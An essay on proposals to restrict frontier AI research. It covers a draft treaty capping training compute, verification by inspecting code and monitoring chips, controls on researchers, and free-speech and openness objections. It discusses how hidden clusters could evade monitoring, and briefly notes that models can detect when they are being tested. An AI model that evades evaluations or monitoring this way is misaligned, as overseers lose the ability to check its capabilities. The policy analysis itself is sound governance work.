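*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty-like agreement. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could lawfully train a model like it from scratch again. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility.

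Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways to train AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to get around the limits on training runs
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the office for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not share or assist it. In the text, assistance explicitly includes funding, teaching and publishing.

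An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader. It restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any method that made frontier AI more efficient to develop or use. The 2025 text applies only to research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine inspections. This leaves more research legal but requires officials to predict what a method will lead to, which they could hardly have done for the first GRPO paper.

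Scher and colleagues restrict research because they don't think limits on training runs would hold without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> after

ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without approval.

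### Further publication

Once the core idea is public, a ban on publishing can still hold back later papers that correct its faults or show how to use it in larger models. For example, the DAPO team's changes to the published formula closed a 17-point gap with DeepSeek, and Kuaishou's team had adopted several of them a month later. A ban that started in late January 2025 could have kept those changes from Kuaishou, at least until its own engineers worked them out. That might not have taken long, since another group independently found one of the same defects in the formula within days of the DAPO paper.

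*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check that researchers are obeying such a ban. Under one of these, pre-publication review, organisations and researchers working close to prohibited topics would send their results to the authorities. The authorities would check them for prohibited research, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. These reviewers could refuse permission to publish, whereas the NSA's reviewers could only make suggestions to cryptographers.

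Scher notes that computer scientists often work in public code repositories and that those in high-risk areas would have to stop doing so. A reviewer who saw only formal papers would have missed Muon, which spread through a public speed contest and a web page with a few lines of code. Scher also suggests having researchers register their plans in advance, but warns that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Prediction is easier once an idea is known to be important, because reviewers can then look for work that extends it.

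### Unpublished refinements

Leading developers often know more about a method than they have published. Scher proposes that they secure the algorithms and data they have not yet released. He writes that if they neither published nor leaked these, other groups would have only what they could learn from the open-source community, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". He doesn't derive this figure, but it is consistent with the lag of open models, which also includes the time needed to train them.

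Securing these refinements is one of the more practical late controls, because it needs the cooperation of only a few companies and does not require anyone to withdraw anything. But Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and Barnett and Scher think developers probably neglect their security even more than that of weights. Scher expects securing them to slow forbidden projects at first, but this would be a one-time delay and would give no continuing assurance that the projects had not caught up.

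The length of the delay would depend on how much it costs to rediscover the refinement. The DAPO team found better settings in weeks by experimenting on a mid-sized model. Rules that appear only across many large training runs, such as DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws, would cost more to find and would probably stay secret for longer.

The draft agreement also covers researchers who discover a prohibited method by accident. Each country would set up a secure channel where they could report the discovery instead of publishing it in a journal.

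### Trained models and data

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why a control on trained models has to come before their release. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone can run a copy on a few. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Even a government that had deleted a model could not prove to a rival that it had kept no copy.

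When a method is public but few strong models use it, a government can still stop the next developer from releasing a strong model that uses it. R1 was a strong model released on the same day as its method, so a government could then have restricted only what people made with R1, such as the sets of its answers that Hugging Face and others published. Without those sets, each group would have had to run R1 itself to collect training examples. Hugging Face's first, slow attempt at this used 16 high-end chips, which the draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring.

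Scher also suggests that inspectors examine new models' training data. If the rules limited training on text written by other AI systems, for example, inspectors could search the data for such text. This check could catch distillation long after the original model came out. But it would depend on proving which data a developer had used, and he says the existing methods for that are not ready.

### People

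A government can discourage researchers from developing a method they already know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments might be able to keep track of the hundreds of critical staff, and perhaps the thousands of technical staff at the leading companies.

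Under Article IX of the draft, officials from the United States and China could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues would also offer incentives, citing the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

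Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law and that investors would leave. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends heavily on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

The guess is about research effort, and progress might fall by less than effort does. If progress fell to a tenth of its former rate, the hundredfold drop in training cost would take 42 years instead of 4.2. But researchers often duplicate one another's work and try the most promising ideas first, so losing nine in ten of them might not eliminate nine-tenths of the discoveries. If progress depended on the square root of effort, for instance, the same drop would take 13 years. The researchers who continued would not be a random tenth,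 either. Scher counts secret government projects, with highly competent security and possibly hidden data centres, among the main threats.

### Use in large training runs

The most promising of the late controls leaves the idea alone and restricts its use at large scale. Scher imagines a group that does forbidden research on a small hidden cluster and discovers a better training method. To get its full benefit, the group wants a much larger cluster, and the authorities monitor all of those. The check would work like this:

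1. Anyone who trains a model on a monitored cluster submits the training run to inspectors, including all the code.
2. The inspectors, or an automated system that protects commercial secrets, identify the methods in the code.
3. They check that each method was either known before the ban or has no relevance to frontier AI.
4. A new and relevant method suggests that somebody has done prohibited research.

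This check would work best against ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size, and would do little against ideas that are useful in small models. TinyZero's developers showed R1's method working for less than $30, and no inspector would have seen their code. Scher acknowledges that the check also fails if a group has a secret data centre large enough for the final training run.

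Under this scheme, inspectors would allow any idea that became public before the ban, because it would count as known. For a late control to restrict the method that caused the alarm, the authorities would have to prohibit it by name or leave it off a list of approved methods. Scher and colleagues propose such a list for the medium-sized training runs that their agreement allows.

The limit of 16 chips allows quite large experiments. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a group's 16 chips would reach the 10<sup>22</sup> threshold in about 18 days and the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold in about five years. The group would be breaking the agreement after 18 days, but no monitor would be present to detect it.

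As a backup, Scher suggests that outside testers look for models that improve for no apparent reason. If developers are allowed neither more computing nor new methods, a better model suggests that somebody is cheating. He treats such an improvement only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

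### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to do so later. He lists the developments that could stop them from restraining it and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
| Release of a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
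| Failure of restrictions on research | Difficult |
| Loss of track of existing chips | Difficult |
| Subversion of chip monitoring | Yes |
| Refusal by some states to accept inspections | Yes |

He argues that governments can restrain dangerous AI as long as training it requires clusters large enough to find and monitor. But better algorithms shrink those clusters, and nobody can take the algorithms back. He cites estimates that the computing required falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the upper end, a hundredfold fall would take about 13 months. If progress continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model, and trying to monitor chips would then be hopeless.

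Barnett also argues that governments will not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs. He therefore wants them to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, following AI capabilities and talking to rival governments. None of these steps restricts research, although he thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research.

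Late controls could still have a role. Algorithmic progress is irreversible in that published discoveries cannot be undone, but a government can still try to prevent new ones. Barnett's own plan would begin after decades of open publication, and it could work as long as dangerous models still needed more hardware than people could hide. Each discovery made before the plan began would make the controls more intrusive, because inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, but it would not immediately make them useless.

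The claim that nobody can see the point of no return is a weaker guide to timing. In 2015 it would have supported early action as well as it does now, so a government can't use it to decide how much to sacrifice this year. It is persuasive for preparations that require little sacrifice, such as tracking chips, which would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be distant. A ban on research would require considerable sacrifice from the first day, and Barnett does not recommend one yet.

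### Hidden experiments and AI researchers

Much AI research uses so little equipment that inspectors couldn't find it. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the number the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Scher himself calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A ban might therefore stop law-abiding researchers while lawbreakers continued the work.

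He replies that many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas were worth keeping. This is a good answer for methods whose benefits appear only in large pretraining runs, but it is less convincing for improvements to post-training, which a group can test on models that anyone can download.

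AI systems that do research are harder to control than people. Controls on people depend on few people being able to do this work, but a capable enough AI model could do it for anyone with the weights and some chips. Copies of a model are also harder to find than human experts, particularly if the model can run on a home computer. The agents in Prime Intellect's contest were already good at tuning and combining known methods, which is the kind of work a late control would be meant to stop.

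Scher considers it an advantage for enforcement that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than surveillance of people. He suggests scanning what models are asked to do, allowing chips to run only approved models, and preventing developers from training models that are good at AI research, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. But scanning and lists of approved models work only on chips that the authorities monitor, and limits on training come too late for models that already exist. He concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge and would become more dangerous once research no longer needed human experts.

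### Abuse of power

Caputo (2025) gives the main liberal objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He thinks controls on algorithmic ideas would be unlikely to work for very long and probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Officials would struggle to know which ideas to control. Researchers would have to register possible breakthroughs with the government, which would slow useful work for an uncertain benefit, and the government could easily abuse these powers. He would allow secrecy only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas.

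The proposed controls could be abused. Under some of them, officials could read researchers' code, put monitoring software on their computers, question them about their work and forbid them to teach. A government could use these powers against its critics or to protect a favoured company. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) favours controls on some kinds of information, but warns that excessive regulation could entrench the values of a few powerful groups.

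Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that a government could misuse their scheme, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse by keeping the rules narrow, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent. Scher adds that automated code reviews could report violations without showing inspectors anything else.

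These safeguards would help, but the draft also lets officials redefine restricted research as the field changes. They would need that power to keep up with new methods, but they could also use it to widen rules that started out narrow. The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only people who think it is likely and near. Anyone who doubts that will see little benefit to justify a powerful new surveillance system.

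Caputo supports his claim that secrecy would fail by noting that DeepSeek matched o1 within a few months. This is strong evidence against relying on one company's secrecy, but weaker evidence against a ban on the whole field, because DeepSeek was free to do the research, hire people for it and publish the result. No government has tried such a ban on machine learning, so nobody knows how much it would have delayed DeepSeek.

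He also suggests patent buyouts as a gentler tool. A government would buy the patent on a dangerous method from its inventor, which would reward the work and give the government a say over who used it. However, patent offices normally publish the inventions they protect, so a buyout would be a poor way to keep an idea secret, though it could help control the lawful use of one that is already public.

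### Free speech

In the United States, a government must meet a very demanding legal standard to prevent a publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech extends to computer source code. A paper on reinforcement learning is a less immediate military threat than the dangerous secrets either side gave as examples in those cases, so a ban on publishing it would be vulnerable in court.

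Supporters of a ban can point to the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons data, which the NSA's director once hoped to copy for cryptography. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional. Their best chance to do so came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A late control on a machine learning method could easily fail the same way, because someone else may publish the method before the court rules.

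Governments have other options that raise fewer free-speech problems. They can attach secrecy conditions to research grants, enforce confidentiality agreements employees have signed, or regulate large training runs, which are more industrial activity than speech. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. For an idea that is already public, regulating training runs has better legal prospects and would do more good.

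### The value of openness

Open publication lets outsiders check claims about AI. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers found flaws in popular training software and in claims about what reinforcement learning had achieved. They could do this because DeepSeek had described its method and others had shared their code. If safety researchers don't know how a company trained a model, they have less idea where to look for dangerous behaviour and must rely more on what the company tells them.

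Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff used one to analyse an attack on their systems. A ban on new open models and methods would leave defenders with older tools, while a foreign intelligence service might ignore it.

The draft agreement partly addresses this. People could keep using existing models, and most applied research would stay legal. The controlled class would allow some sensitive research to continue under supervision. But safety research and capability research often overlap. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it both safer and more useful, and an official would have to decide which effect mattered more. Scher warns that even well-meaning authorities could damage legitimate research by applying the rules badly.

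Governments could try sharing sensitive methods only with approved safety researchers. This would preserve some outside checking, but it would exclude newcomers, who have done much of the useful work on R1. The secret would also get harder to keep as more people were approved.

### Countries that do not sign

A ban can also fail because some countries refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

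They expect most other countries to follow the two leading powers. Members would have access to AI chips, while the agreement would normally deny non-members both chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition could impose sanctions on a country that continued and, as a last resort, disrupt its AI projects. Barnett says this might mean military force in extreme cases, and acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it.

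These measures are much better suited to chips than to ideas. A chip embargo could keep a small country from training a huge model, but it would not stop that country's researchers from reading old papers, improving the methods and publishing results that researchers in member countries could then read. Barnett also notes that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A single non-member country with a good university could therefore undermine controls on publication while posing little threat to controls on large training runs.

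### The law at the end of 2026

No government has put the draft agreement into force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still wrote in the July 2026 version that the political will for it did not exist.

Existing AI laws mostly regulate models, chips and services rather than the publication of methods. Caputo reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States, Britain and China in early 2025, and none of the provisions he describes forbids researchers to publish a training method. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The United States restricted exports of chips and some closed weights, though the controls on weights, since repealed, exempted published models. China regulated particular AI services.

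Some older American laws could apply to a machine learning method in certain cases. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order inventors not to disclose or use their inventions, but only if they apply for patents. Export law can require a company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, and separate rules cover military technology. But American export rules generally exempt information that is already public. Neither the 1951 law nor the export rules would ordinarily stop a university group from posting a paper like the one on GRPO.

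None of these laws is a general ban on publishing machine learning methods. Some country could still have had one by December 2026, since Caputo's review covered only four jurisdictions and is nearly two years old. Governments can also impose secrecy on individual projects without announcing it.
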